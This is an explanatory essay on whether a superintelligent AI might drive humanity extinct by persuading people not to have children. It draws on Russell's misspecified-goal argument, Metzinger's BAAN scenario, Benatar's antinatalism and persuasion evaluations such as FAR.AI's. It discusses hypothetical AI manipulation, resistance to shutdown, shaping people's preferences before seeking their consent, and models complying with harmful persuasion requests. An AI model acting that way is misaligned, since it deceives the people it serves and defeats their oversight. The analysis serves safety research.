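# Would a superintelligent AI persuade humans to stop having children? Alignment and the limits of persuasion

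## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) includes a small debate about a scenario in which a very capable AI causes human extinction without killing anyone, by convincing people to stop having children. The population ages and shrinks until nobody is left. If births stopped completely, the last people born would be dead in roughly 120 years.

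The AI in the scenario is a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Some experts use the word for a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) notes. How far the AI exceeds humans matters here, because an AI only slightly better than the best human advocate would presumably meet much the same stubbornness that human advocates do.

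### Four steps

For the scenario to come about, four things would have to be true:

1. The AI comes to favour an end to human births, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.
2. It chooses persuasion over other means, such as force or secret sterilisation.
3. It can persuade people on a matter as costly and personal as whether to have a child.
4. It persuades nearly everyone, and the effect lasts long enough.

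Each step presupposes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

If each of the four steps had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. This only illustrates the arithmetic, because nobody has good estimates for the steps. The steps also depend on one another. An AI that expected people to refuse would have a reason to pick another method, so a reason to doubt that it could persuade people is also a reason to doubt that it would try.

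"Nearly everyone" is vague, but the total fertility rate helps make it more precise. This is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, and about 2.1 keeps a population constant. It differs from the crude birth rate, which counts births per thousand inhabitants per year and is therefore lower in a population with many old people. If the worldwide total fertility rate fell to 1.05, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and humanity could still recover if people changed their minds. Extinction follows only if the rate drops to zero or stays below replacement for a great many generations, and in the second case the AI's influence has to outlast everyone it first convinced.

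### Who holds what

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine with the wrong objective could decide to persuade people to stop having children while doing what its makers asked. His example, which Wells reports in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, is a climate-control system that is not allowed to kill people and so might convince them to have fewer children. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), instead imagined a kind and well-informed superintelligence that concludes it is in the best interest of future conscious beings not to exist. Lukas Gloor's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* argues that the AI's conclusion would depend on what its makers meant by "ethics".

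Sceptics have argued, mostly in online discussions, that no amount of intelligence would let an AI talk every human out of having children. Metzinger, who wrote the best-known version of the scenario, partly agrees. He expects that humans would reject the AI's conclusion and declare war on it. Some people who fear extinction from AI also doubt that a superintelligence would use arguments when it had quicker methods.

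The literature directly on this question is small, consisting of Metzinger's essay, Gloor's reply on a research institute's blog, a remark by Russell in a radio interview, and short passages elsewhere. Nearly all of it relies on thought experiments. Metzinger gives no probability for his scenario and says it is not a prediction. No experiment has tested the four steps together, and the available measurements come from studies of related subjects, such as persuasion and birth rates.

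Metzinger's AI is an antinatalist, meaning that it considers bringing new people into existence wrong or bad. Russell's climate system is not, because it would have no opinion about birth as such and would aim only to reduce carbon dioxide. Häyry and Sukenick warn in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* that the word has no universally accepted definition. Most academic writers use it for a moral view, but two French dictionaries apply it to anyone or anything that aims to reduce the number of births, which would include a government handing out contraceptives to slow population growth. Antinatalism also differs from not wanting children. A couple who don't have children because they like to travel are childfree, and they become antinatalists if they conclude that other people ought not to have children either.

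Antinatalists generally do not want to kill anyone. *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher*, for example, treats extinction as the inevitable result of having no births, and supports only voluntary extinction. An AI that adopted antinatalism in its usual form would therefore have a principled reason to persuade people and leave the decision to them, whereas Russell's climate system would persuade people only because someone had ruled out killing them.

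### Persuasion, manipulation and changes of value

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's own judgement through deception or by exploiting weaknesses. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a fitness coach. Citing the proven health benefits of exercise is rational persuasion, while shaming the client's body is manipulation. The same coach may do both, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice.

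They treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, notes that some authors use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. It adds that people or AI systems told to change someone's opinion are likely to mix rational persuasion with manipulation. An experiment can therefore show that an AI changed people's opinions without showing how.

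An AI that gives a couple accurate figures on the cost of raising a child is persuading them rationally. If it invents a risk of birth defects, it is deceiving them, and deception is a special case of manipulation. It can also manipulate without saying anything false, for example by exploiting a woman's fear of turning into her own mother. Threatening to cut off the couple's income would be coercion. A clinic that fits long-acting contraceptives unless the patient objects is nudging, because it changes the default without removing any options. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish coercion and nudging from manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. An AI that relied on threats would no longer be carrying out the plan at issue here.

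Whether an influence bypasses someone's judgement is an unreliable test of manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that the test counts some things that aren't manipulation and misses some that are. When people take another person's word for something, they often don't consciously reason about it, yet few would call that manipulation. Secrecy isn't a decisive test either, since *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats it as a common feature of manipulation but not a necessary one.

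It is hard to say whether people who take a superintelligence's word have used their judgement or handed it over. In Metzinger's scenario, people already accept the AI as an authority on ethics, so a couple might decide not to have children because it advised them not to, much as patients follow a doctor's advice. Gloor suggests a stricter standard. He thinks people might accept the AI's conclusion if it could win them over "without trickery", through intellectual arguments alone, and show them that its reasoning matched what they care about on reflection.

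Persuasion can change someone's beliefs about facts, or it can cause value change, which is a lasting change in what they care about. A couple who postpone children because an AI forecasts a war may still want them, and may have them if no war comes. For the effect to last for decades, persuasion would probably have to change people's values, including those of any children born in the meantime.

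An AI is aligned if it pursues what the relevant people want or would endorse, which is different from obeying them. A waiter who knows a guest is allergic to nuts but serves her the nut cake she ordered has obeyed her without doing what she would endorse. Metzinger says his scenario involves no alignment problem, but competing definitions of alignment put that in doubt.

### Could, would and wrong

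People discussing this scenario often conflate three claims: that an AI could persuade humans to stop having children, that it would, and that doing so would be wrong. Even if an AI could do it, whether it would depends on its values and reasons. Neither of the first two claims settles whether it would be wrong.

The first two of the four steps depend mainly on the AI's goals and choices, and the last two mainly on its ability. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured a similar distinction in experiments with 10,101 participants. They recorded how often a model used manipulative tactics (propensity) and how far people's beliefs and behaviour shifted (efficacy). Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. So a model that seldom tries to manipulate people may still be effective when it does, and a highly persuasive model may have no inclination to end births.

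The moral claim requires judging the method and the result separately. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation is always harmful as a process, because it does not respect the target's capacity to deliberate; whether the outcome is also harmful depends on what the target ends up believing or doing. Honest persuasion can also have harmful results, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of someone persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal who cannot know that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

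Suppose the AI argues honestly and every listener freely agrees. A philosopher who thinks extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves would find little to object to. Häyry and Sukenick argue that voluntary extinction, understood correctly, should not trouble people too much. But a utilitarian who counts the happiness of people not yet born would call the same outcome a catastrophe, even though everyone chose it freely.

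A morally perfect AI would not necessarily protect the species either. The philosophers Müller and Cannon admit that objective morality could prescribe human extinction, and *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses this possibility. Few people believe that morality does prescribe it. But the claim that "a good AI would never do this" assumes an answer to a disputed question in ethics, and anyone who offers it as reassurance needs to argue for that answer.

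### How researchers measure persuasion

Evidence on what an AI could do is mostly reported in two units, one of which is the percentage point, the difference between two percentages. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes a study in which people talked with either an AI or one of 18 recruited canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised 10.8 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did, or nearly 11 pence more per person. If the canvassers had raised 30 per cent of the bonus (an invented figure), the AI would have raised 40.8 per cent, which is 10.8 percentage points more but 36 per cent more in relative terms. Studies of opinion use points similarly on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, where a move from 40 to 45 is a shift of 5 points.

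Standard deviations let researchers compare effects measured on different scales. A standard deviation is about how far answers in a group typically lie from the average. If it is 25 points on the 0 to 100 scale, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. On a 1 to 7 questionnaire with a standard deviation of 1.5, a shift of 0.3 points is the same size. When answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 moves a person from the middle of the group to above about 58 per cent of it.

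Figures in both units are usually averages, which don't show who moved. An average shift of 5 points could come from everybody moving by 5, or from one person in ten moving by 50 and the rest not moving. The difference hardly matters for a charity appeal, but an AI that had to convince nearly every would-be parent on Earth would fail in the second case, because nine people in ten would not have moved.

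## The view that a badly chosen goal would lead an AI to this plan

Russell described his climate-control system on BBC Radio 4 in 2019. Its makers want to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and the system works out, in the words Wells quotes, that "the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings". If its makers had ruled out killing, it might instead convince people to have fewer children until nobody was left. According to the BBC's *AI could become 'an enemy of the human race' warns expert*, Russell worried that AI would become "too competent" at objectives people had not thought through.

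Wells quotes Russell on the first step but only paraphrases him on the second, about children. In a New York Times article from the same year, Russell (2019) asked what would happen if such a system decided "to reduce the human population to zero", but did not say how it would do so. In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, a podcast interview, the host, Kurt Andersen, brought up an AI that makes everyone stop having babies, and Russell agreed that this was the kind of case he meant. The persuasion plan is little more than a passing remark, and the reason to take it seriously is Russell's general argument about badly specified goals.

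### What a prohibition does to the search

Engineers usually choose an objective for a machine, which then looks for the actions that best achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model of AI. He thinks it is a mistake, because nobody can write down everything people care about. He told Andersen that a passenger who asks a taxi driver to go to the airport doesn't need to add that the driver shouldn't run over pedestrians on the way. A machine that pursues only the stated objective acts as if people did not care about anything its makers left out, which in the climate example was the survival of humanity.

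The roboticist Rodney Brooks finds this implausible. He argues that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that the program may well understand this, but the problems would not count in the score it uses to compare plans. Brooks's objection still partly applies to this example. Today's language models learn from human writing, and a model asked to fix the climate would know that its user wanted to survive. Whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on what its training had rewarded, which developers can also get wrong.

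An example with invented numbers shows what happens when the makers add a prohibition. The system scores four plans by G, the percentage of the excess carbon dioxide that would eventually be gone, and picks the permitted plan with the highest G. Persuasion scores slightly below sterilisation because some people would refuse. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air score lowest because people would keep emitting it.

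| Plan | G | Rank with no prohibition | Rank after "do not kill" | Rank after "do not sterilise" as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 95 | 1 | – | – |
| Secretly sterilise everyone | 85 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Persuade everyone to stop having children | 80 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Remove carbon dioxide with machines | 60 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The rule "Do not kill" removes one plan from the list without changing any scores, so the system chooses the plan with the next-highest score. Here that is secret sterilisation, which Russell's story skips. Persuasion ranks first only after a second prohibition, and the plan the makers wanted ranks first only after a third. A superintelligence would also consider far more than four plans, including many its makers had never thought of.

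Russell compares this to tax law. Legislators have been writing tax law for 6,000 years, he told Andersen, and clever lawyers still find ways around it because their clients don't want to pay. He concludes that the only solution is a machine that "wants to pay its taxes". In the example, the makers could do this by subtracting 50 points from any plan that leaves no future generations. The first three plans would then drop to 45, 35 and 30, and the plan to use the machines would score highest, with 60, without any prohibition.

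That repair is easy when the makers know what they forgot. They could also try a broad prohibition, such as "do nothing that most people would object to on reflection", which would probably cover both sterilisation and mass persuasion. But the system would then have to predict what people would object to on reflection, which is most of the original problem.

A more modest goal than saving the climate could also lead an AI to discourage births. An AI told to sell IVF, a fertility treatment, might encourage people to delay having children, because older couples more often need help to conceive. This would probably lower the number of births, but the AI would have a reason to stop well short of extinction, since it needs customers who want children.

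### Why choose a plan that takes a century?

In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell speculated that a superintelligence might end life on Earth much more quickly, by sucking the heat out of the atmosphere so that everyone froze to death in 20 minutes. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) leave out extinction through falling birth rates and concentrate on scenarios in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans, because killing is more abrupt and therefore arguably more urgent to prevent.

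The scores in the table ignore time. Suppose the machines need 30 years to do their work and persuasion needs 100, and the system values a result less the later it arrives, at a fixed rate r per year. A plan that achieves G after t years is then worth

G × (1 − r)^t

Persuasion is worth more than the machines only if 80 × (1 − r)^100 is greater than 60 × (1 − r)^30, which means r must be below about 0.4 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, the machines are worth about 44 and persuasion about 29. So on these numbers the AI would choose persuasion only if it were almost indifferent to delay. That's possible, because its makers might set a target without a deadline. But people who build a climate system presumably want results in their own lifetimes, and if they say so, the AI would have much less reason to choose the slow plan.

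The example also overlooks that much of the carbon dioxide people have emitted will stay in the air for centuries. Levels would still be above preindustrial ones when the last person died, so the system would have to remove the excess itself. If it could do that on the necessary scale, it would have less reason to get rid of people, who would matter mainly as a source of new emissions.

Persuasion is usually legal and doesn't look like an attack, so an AI that expected resistance might accept a long delay to face less of it.

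### Would people notice and switch it off?

A collapse in births would show up in official statistics long before it threatened the species, and people would have decades to turn the system off. Russell thinks they would fail, because a machine that is switched off cannot achieve its objective. A superintelligence would therefore act in advance to prevent this, even if it did not value survival for its own sake. People could no more "just switch it off", he writes, than they could beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he adds that such a machine would probably acquire computing power and physical resources, and defend itself against interference.

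Part of this argument is true by definition. Russell told Andersen that film-makers often ask him how the humans in their story could outwit a superintelligence, and he has to say he can't help, because a machine that humans could outwit wouldn't really be superintelligent. Little follows from this about the weaker systems that would presumably come first. People might catch one of those while it was still bad at hiding its plans.

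The reply also makes the persuasion plan harder to explain. An AI that could stop eight billion people from switching it off could probably use quicker methods than persuasion, while a weaker one would have to avoid being switched off for about a century. The plan makes most sense for an AI of intermediate power, or for a very powerful one whose makers have prevented it from using force but not persuasion. Such an AI would also have some protection if its persuasion worked, because people who agreed with it would see no reason to switch it off.

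Russell's closest real example is social media, where many platforms use algorithms that select posts to maximise clicks. He writes in *Human Compatible* that these algorithms learn to modify "the user’s mind" to increase their own reward, because a user with more predictable tastes is easier to please. If he is right, simple programs have already changed what people want on a large scale without anyone asking for it, and the companies have kept them running. The book lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Russell is more cautious in the Aventine interview, where he calls the algorithms "one explanation" for what has happened to society and expects there are many others.

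### Does uncertainty about human preferences close the gap?

Russell proposes replacing fixed objectives with three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. BBC Radio 4's *AI*, a summary of one of his Reith Lectures, describes the resulting machines as deferential, cautious and willing to be switched off.

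Another invented example shows why uncertainty would make a machine ask first. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people would welcome a plan, which would then be worth 10 to them, and a 40 per cent chance that they would hate it, which would make it worth −100. If the machine goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34

If it asks, and drops the plan when people refuse, the expected value is

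0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking people what they want, so a standard AI built to manage the climate wouldn't ask. One built on Russell's principles would ask before it interfered with "the existence of a future human generation", as he put it to Andersen, because it would be uncertain how people felt about that. Nearly everyone would say no, and the machine would have to find another way to deal with the carbon dioxide.

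The same arithmetic can give the machine a motive to change people's preferences. If it could persuade people before asking, raising the chance of a yes from 60 to 95 per cent, asking would be worth 9.5 instead of 6. This holds if the machine judges the plan by the preferences people have after it has talked to them. If it uses their earlier preferences, it gains nothing, because a person who would originally have hated the plan still counts as a loss. Russell wants machines to learn people's "true, underlying preferences", so he would presumably reject consent that the machine had produced. But the three principles on their own don't specify which preferences count when the machine can influence them. They would stop the climate system as he describes it, which never asks anyone, but they might not stop one that spent 20 years making childlessness attractive and then asked.

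Designers would also have to decide whether to count people who may never exist. Russell includes "generations yet unborn" among those whose objectives matter. But if an AI persuades everyone to stop having children, these generations will never exist, so they will never have preferences that it could violate.

Russell thought in 2019 that the necessary research might take a decade, and that regulators would then have to make sure developers adopted the results. Someone who wanted an AI to end humanity would have no reason to adopt them voluntarily.

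### When people supply the goal

Nobody in Russell's example wants extinction, but Elon Musk raised the possibility that somebody might. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, which Wright reports in *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk claimed that some environmentalists are "extinctionists" who see humanity as a plague on the Earth. He said that if they programmed an AI, its utility function (the score it tries to maximise) would be human extinction. He was thinking of Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who believes the best thing people can do for the planet is to stop having children.

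Musk seemed to have two routes in mind. In one, extinctionists deliberately give an AI their goal. In the other, which he called the biggest danger, developers "implicitly" pass on a philosophy he considers prevalent in San Francisco. His evidence was that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not Donald Trump. That might indicate a political slant, but it has hardly any bearing on whether an AI would want humanity to end. Musk himself thought a good outcome was most likely.

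An AI that shared Knight's aims would fit the persuasion scenario better than the climate system does, because Knight's movement wants people to choose extinction. Musk overlooked this when he imagined an AI that adopts Knight's philosophy and then decides to "engineer that outcome". Critch and Tsimerman also mention the movement, which they date to 1991, as an example of a group that has openly called for extinction. But their scenario involves people who want to destroy humanity violently and use simulated worlds to train themselves and their AI systems for an attack. The existence of a group that asks people not to have children is weak evidence that anyone would attempt such an attack.

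Russell's argument also depends on a mistake, and there would be none if programmers deliberately gave an AI such a goal. The AI would be doing what they wanted, at everyone else's expense. Russell does discuss AI that serves only its owner, and doubts that it would work out well, since it would do anything that benefited the owner as long as the owner suffered no consequences.

Today's extinctionists could start more simply, by asking an existing chatbot to argue for them. The research organisation FAR.AI has tested how readily models agree to such requests. In its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, released in August 2025, researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of a claim, and the user begins by explaining their own view of it. The researchers then count how often the model tries. The claims range from "cake is better than pie" to terrorist recruitment. In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude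 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to persuade almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. On clearly harmful topics, even the most cautious of them tried in about a quarter of cases.

In tests of newer models, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for clearly harmful positions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time at its low reasoning setting, compared with 35 per cent for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the high setting, the rate was about 25 per cent. The wording of the request also made some difference. When the researchers removed a sentence describing the task as a research study and another telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75 per cent of the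 time.

In the test's category on undermining human control, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests, although earlier models had refused almost none. These figures may not hold for models released since February 2026, because Gemini's rates had already varied widely between releases.

Advocating childlessness is legal, and the position has serious philosophical defenders, so models would probably treat a request to argue for it more like the controversial topics, on which they rarely refused in 2025, than like a request to promote terrorism. An extinctionist could therefore probably get an AI to make the case today. The test does not measure whether anyone would be convinced. Kowal and colleagues consider it unethical to test extreme persuasion on real people, but they infer from studies of other subjects, such as vaccination and voting, that it could sometimes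 succeed.

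## The view that a benevolent AI might judge human births to be wrong

The AI in Metzinger's scenario has no faulty goal, and no extinctionist controls it. It comes to oppose human births because it cares about the people those births would produce. Metzinger, a German philosopher who works on consciousness, published his BAAN essay on the website Edge in August 2017. In numbered steps, his argument runs:

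1. A superintelligence exists, and people accept it as an authority on ethics as well as on facts.
2. It is altruistic and fully respects people's interests and the values they gave it, including the value they place on happiness.
3. It discovers that sentient beings suffer much more often than they can notice, and that their lives almost never reach even a neutral balance.
4. It finds that suffering is more urgent than happiness, so that reducing the one matters more than increasing the other.
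5. No one can suffer from not existing.
6. Not existing is therefore in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
7. Humans cannot see this, because evolution has given them an overriding drive to exist.

Metzinger offers the scenario as a "cognitive tool" to keep the debate about AI from becoming shallow. It only has to be conceivable to serve that purpose, but whether it could happen depends on how plausible its premises are.

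Premises 3 and 4 can partly stand in for each other. Suppose a life contains H hours of happiness and S hours of equally intense suffering, and an hour of suffering counts w times as much as an hour of happiness. The life is then worth

H − w × S

Suppose a person believes their life contains 60,000 happy hours and 40,000 unhappy ones. If w, the weight given to suffering relative to happiness, is 1, the life is worth 20,000. If w is 2, it is worth −20,000, and it is worth nothing when w is 1.5. But if the person has miscounted and the true figures are 45,000 and 55,000, the life is worth −10,000 even when w is 1. An AI that gave happiness and suffering equal weight could therefore still judge births to be wrong if it found that people were unhappy more often than happy. An AI that found people to be mostly happy would need a high value of w to reach the same judgment.

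Metzinger argues that suffering deserves extra weight because it comes with an urge to make it stop and a feeling of losing control, whereas a happy person usually has no strong wish to be happier. He also appeals to the common intuition that helping someone in pain is more urgent than cheering up someone who is already content. Quillette's *Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety* calls this weighting the hardest assumption to prove. In an earlier essay, *Suffering*, Metzinger (2016) called the priority of reducing suffering "an unargued background assumption". The intuition about urgency is not enough to support his view. A nurse who treats a patient in pain before a bored one is prioritizing among people who already exist, and she can do that without believing that it would have been better if neither had lived.

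### Can people be wrong about their own lives?

Premise 3 contradicts what most people say about themselves. Metzinger attributes this to existence bias, by which he means that "we will simply do almost anything to prolong our own existence", even when doing so is irrational. Psychologists have used the same term for a variant of status-quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever is already there, but Metzinger means a stronger drive to protect life itself, which evolution has built into the nervous system. He suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that an animal that noticed how many of its moments were bad might lose the will to reproduce, so evolution would have favoured animals that deceived themselves.

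In the BAAN argument, existence bias explains both why people don't notice how much they suffer and why they would reject the AI's conclusion. This makes the argument difficult to test. If someone says she likes her life, the bias would lead her to say that, so her answer can't count against premise 3. Her answer doesn't support the premise either. A bias gives people a reason to doubt their judgement, but they would still need separate evidence that the judgement is wrong.

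Metzinger ran small pilot studies with advanced philosophy students at the University of Mainz. A server sent each student ten text messages a day for a week, at random times. After each message, the students decided whether they would take the moment just before it into an afterlife in which their chosen moments would repeat for ever. They chose between 0 and 36 moments, with an average of 11.8, which he reports as almost 31 per cent of the samples. Each student was due 70 messages, so they apparently rated only a little over half. In a second study, he dropped the afterlife and asked whether they would like to relive the moment in this life. The share fell to just over 28 per cent.

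He warns that these data are not significant and that philosophy students are not a representative sample. The question is also a poor measure of suffering, because a moment can be fine without being worth repeating. Few people would choose to relive brushing their teeth, but it doesn't make them suffer. One participant objected similarly that most moments are "just neutral". Metzinger replies that truly neutral moments are rare, and that people often say "neutral" when they are mildly frustrated and have stopped expecting anything better. But if people can't tell whether a moment is neutral, they may not be able to tell whether it is worth reliving either, which would make the 31 per cent figure doubtful too.

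Surveys give a happier picture. The antinatalist philosopher David Benatar cites several in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), including Ed and Carol Diener's "Most People are Happy", but he thinks such self-assessments are extremely unreliable, for three reasons. People remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect too much of the future. They adapt after a misfortune and soon rate their lives about as highly as before. They also judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so a harm that everybody suffers, such as ageing, hardly affects their ratings.

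Another philosopher, Brooke Trisel, objects that much of the research on optimism bias used students, often American ones, and that some studies did not find the bias in Japan. Benatar answers that psychologists have also found it in children and mill-workers. He adds that the Japanese studies measured only what people expected of the future, whereas the bias also affects how they remember the past and rate the present.

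He is probably right that people rate their lives too highly, but that doesn't show their lives are bad. If a woman rates her life at 8 out of 10 and optimism has added a point and a half, her corrected rating is 6.5. The bias would have to be more than twice as large to put her below the middle of the scale, and none of this evidence shows how large it is. Adaptation is also a doubtful example of error. A man who loses a leg and is cheerful again two years later has misjudged his life only if something matters besides how it feels to him. Metzinger's AI counts conscious experiences, so it would have to count his recovery as real.

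A superintelligence might avoid the problems with surveys by measuring feelings directly in the brain. But it would first have to learn which brain states were unpleasant, presumably by asking people.

Benatar also argues that parents who have a child expose it to a risk of terrible harm, an argument that would hold even if most lives went well. He compares this to Russian roulette in which the child is the one who could be harmed. To indicate the odds, he cites a report that more than 116 million Americans have pain lasting weeks to years. A very cautious AI could oppose births on this ground without making any claim about the average life. It would then also have a reason to reduce the risk, for example by curing chronic pain.

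### Benatar's asymmetry

No one suffers from not existing, but no one enjoys it either. If happiness that never happens counted as a loss, it could outweigh the suffering that never happens, and premise 5 would help the AI only if most lives were bad overall. Benatar's best-known argument, from his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*, would close this gap. It compares a world in which a person exists with one in which the same person never does:

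| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | (1) Present: bad | (3) Absent: good |
| Pleasure | (2) Present: good | (4) Absent: not bad |

Benatar compares the cells in each row. "Good" in cell 3 means better than the pain in cell 1, and "not bad" in cell 4 means no worse than the pleasure in cell 2. He concludes that never existing is better overall, because it has an advantage for pain and no disadvantage for pleasure. The amounts of pain and pleasure make no difference to this conclusion. His critic David Boonin imagined a "Lucky Child" who would experience a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain, and Benatar holds that coming into existence would harm even this child.

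Cell 4 carries most of the argument. Benatar defends it by saying that it best explains four judgements he thinks most people share:

- People have a duty not to create someone who would be miserable, but no duty to create someone who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but it isn't strange to decide against having one for that reason.
- Parents can regret, for a child's sake, that they brought a suffering child into the world. Nobody can regret for a child's sake that a happy one never existed.
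- People are sad about strangers who suffer far away, but they don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

David Spurrett argues in *Hooray for babies* that there is too little reason to accept the asymmetry. He points out that many religious people and nationalists do believe in a duty to have children. Benatar replies that they believe they owe it to God or the nation, not to the child. Elizabeth Harman accepts that the judgements are attractive but offers a simpler explanation, that people have stronger reasons to prevent suffering than to create happiness. Draper (2023) objects in *Benatar and Beyond* that a doctor has a much stronger reason to give a dying patient 30 more happy years than a couple has to create someone who would enjoy 30 happy years, although the amount of happiness is the same. Harman's explanation doesn't account for this difference,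 but cell 4 does, because only the patient would be deprived by not getting those years.

Bradley (2010) raises a more technical objection in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*. On one standard definition, something is good if it is better than something indifferent, so anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Pleasure is good, and its absence in someone who never exists is not, so pleasure must be better than that absence. Benatar denies this, and Bradley concludes that Benatar is contradicting himself. Draper reports Benatar's main reply, which is that when he calls pleasure good, he means that it is better than its absence in someone who misses out on it. This avoids the contradiction but requires a less familiar meaning of "good", on which a good thing isn't always better than a thing that isn't good.

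Draper accepts all four cells of Benatar's table but denies that his conclusion follows. Suppose that Jane, if she existed, would have an exceptionally happy life. Her pleasure has value only if she exists, while her pain is bad either way. Her life is therefore better than nothing by the standards that apply if she exists, but worse by those that apply if she doesn't, because they count only her pain. Someone who doesn't yet know whether she will exist has no reason to prefer either set of standards, so neither outcome is better from that position. Draper favours this solution partly because it fits the common-sense view that a very good life is no worse than no life at all. Benatar is unlikely to accept this appeal to common sense, since he thinks optimism distorts it.

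An AI could also accept all of Benatar's table and still favour births. Draper points out that Benatar asks only what is better for the person who might exist, and leaves open whether the world would be better with more happy people in it. An AI whose makers told it to improve the world would be answering the second question.

### Changing minds instead of ending births

Metzinger admits that premise 3 may be false, and that people might be able to make it false. Meditation, new drugs or brain technology could make human lives worth living by the AI's standards. The AI could help by changing how the brain works, until people's lives had a positive balance or they no longer experienced pleasure and pain as opposites. He calls this "Scenario 2".

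His earlier essay gives it some theoretical support. Metzinger argues that suffering requires at least four things: consciousness, an inner model of oneself, a negative state within that model, and an inability to recognise the model as a model, so that the person can't gain distance from the pain. He lists six logically possible ways to minimise suffering, and ending existence is only one of them. Some of the others resemble what Buddhists have tried to achieve through meditation for 25 centuries, such as losing the sense of being a separate self.

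With these alternatives available, an AI would need a reason to choose extinction, and the BAAN essay barely gives one. Near the end, Metzinger asks what would happen if the AI told people that only the original scenario was plausible and justifiable, but he doesn't say why it would think so. He does note that Scenario 2 would leave wild animals suffering even if all humans became "vegan Buddhas". Ending human births wouldn't help those animals either. They can't be persuaded to stop breeding, and human extinction would remove the only species that might one day help them.

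An AI that could persuade eight billion people not to have children could perhaps persuade them to accept a treatment that made them happier, which sounds easier.

An AI that reasoned like Benatar would be harder to satisfy. If any pain makes existing worse than never having existed, a treatment that left people with one toothache in a lifetime of joy would not be enough. Even a life without pain would be no better than never existing. Brown, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, quotes Benatar as writing that such a life "is neither a harm nor a benefit", and argues that this commits Benatar to dubious verdicts. The two arguments for antinatalism would therefore lead an AI to different policies, because Metzinger's depends on how people feel, which an AI could change, while Benatar's would hold in almost any future that contained people.

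### Who decides what "ethics" means?

Metzinger's AI is an authority on ethics in roughly the way a good accountant is, who can tell a client what her own figures add up to. It starts from intuitions people already have, for instance that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and looks for the best way to make them consistent. It has not discovered moral facts that people are too limited to see, since Metzinger holds that there are no moral facts and that a sentence such as "one should always minimise suffering" is neither true nor false.

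Gloor strongly suspects that there is no single correct way to teach an AI to "solve" ethics, because people use words like "ethics" and "altruism" loosely and with different meanings. The AI's makers would have to decide what they meant before it could begin. He borrows the writer Brian Tomasik's phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to describe the hope that AI will decide this for us.

A couple may want a child and also believe that nobody should cause avoidable suffering. If an AI's developers tell it to infer people's values from what they do, it will see that people keep having children and conclude that they value having them. Gloor notes that such an AI could never find that humans are biased, because their behaviour is the standard it uses. If the developers instead ask for what the couple would want if they were better informed and less hypocritical, the AI has to decide which of the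 two attitudes they would give up, and there are many ways to decide. One method dismisses the wish for a child as a product of evolution, while another drops the principle about suffering on the grounds that the couple never meant it to apply to births. Training the AI on examples leaves the same problem to whoever chooses and labels them.

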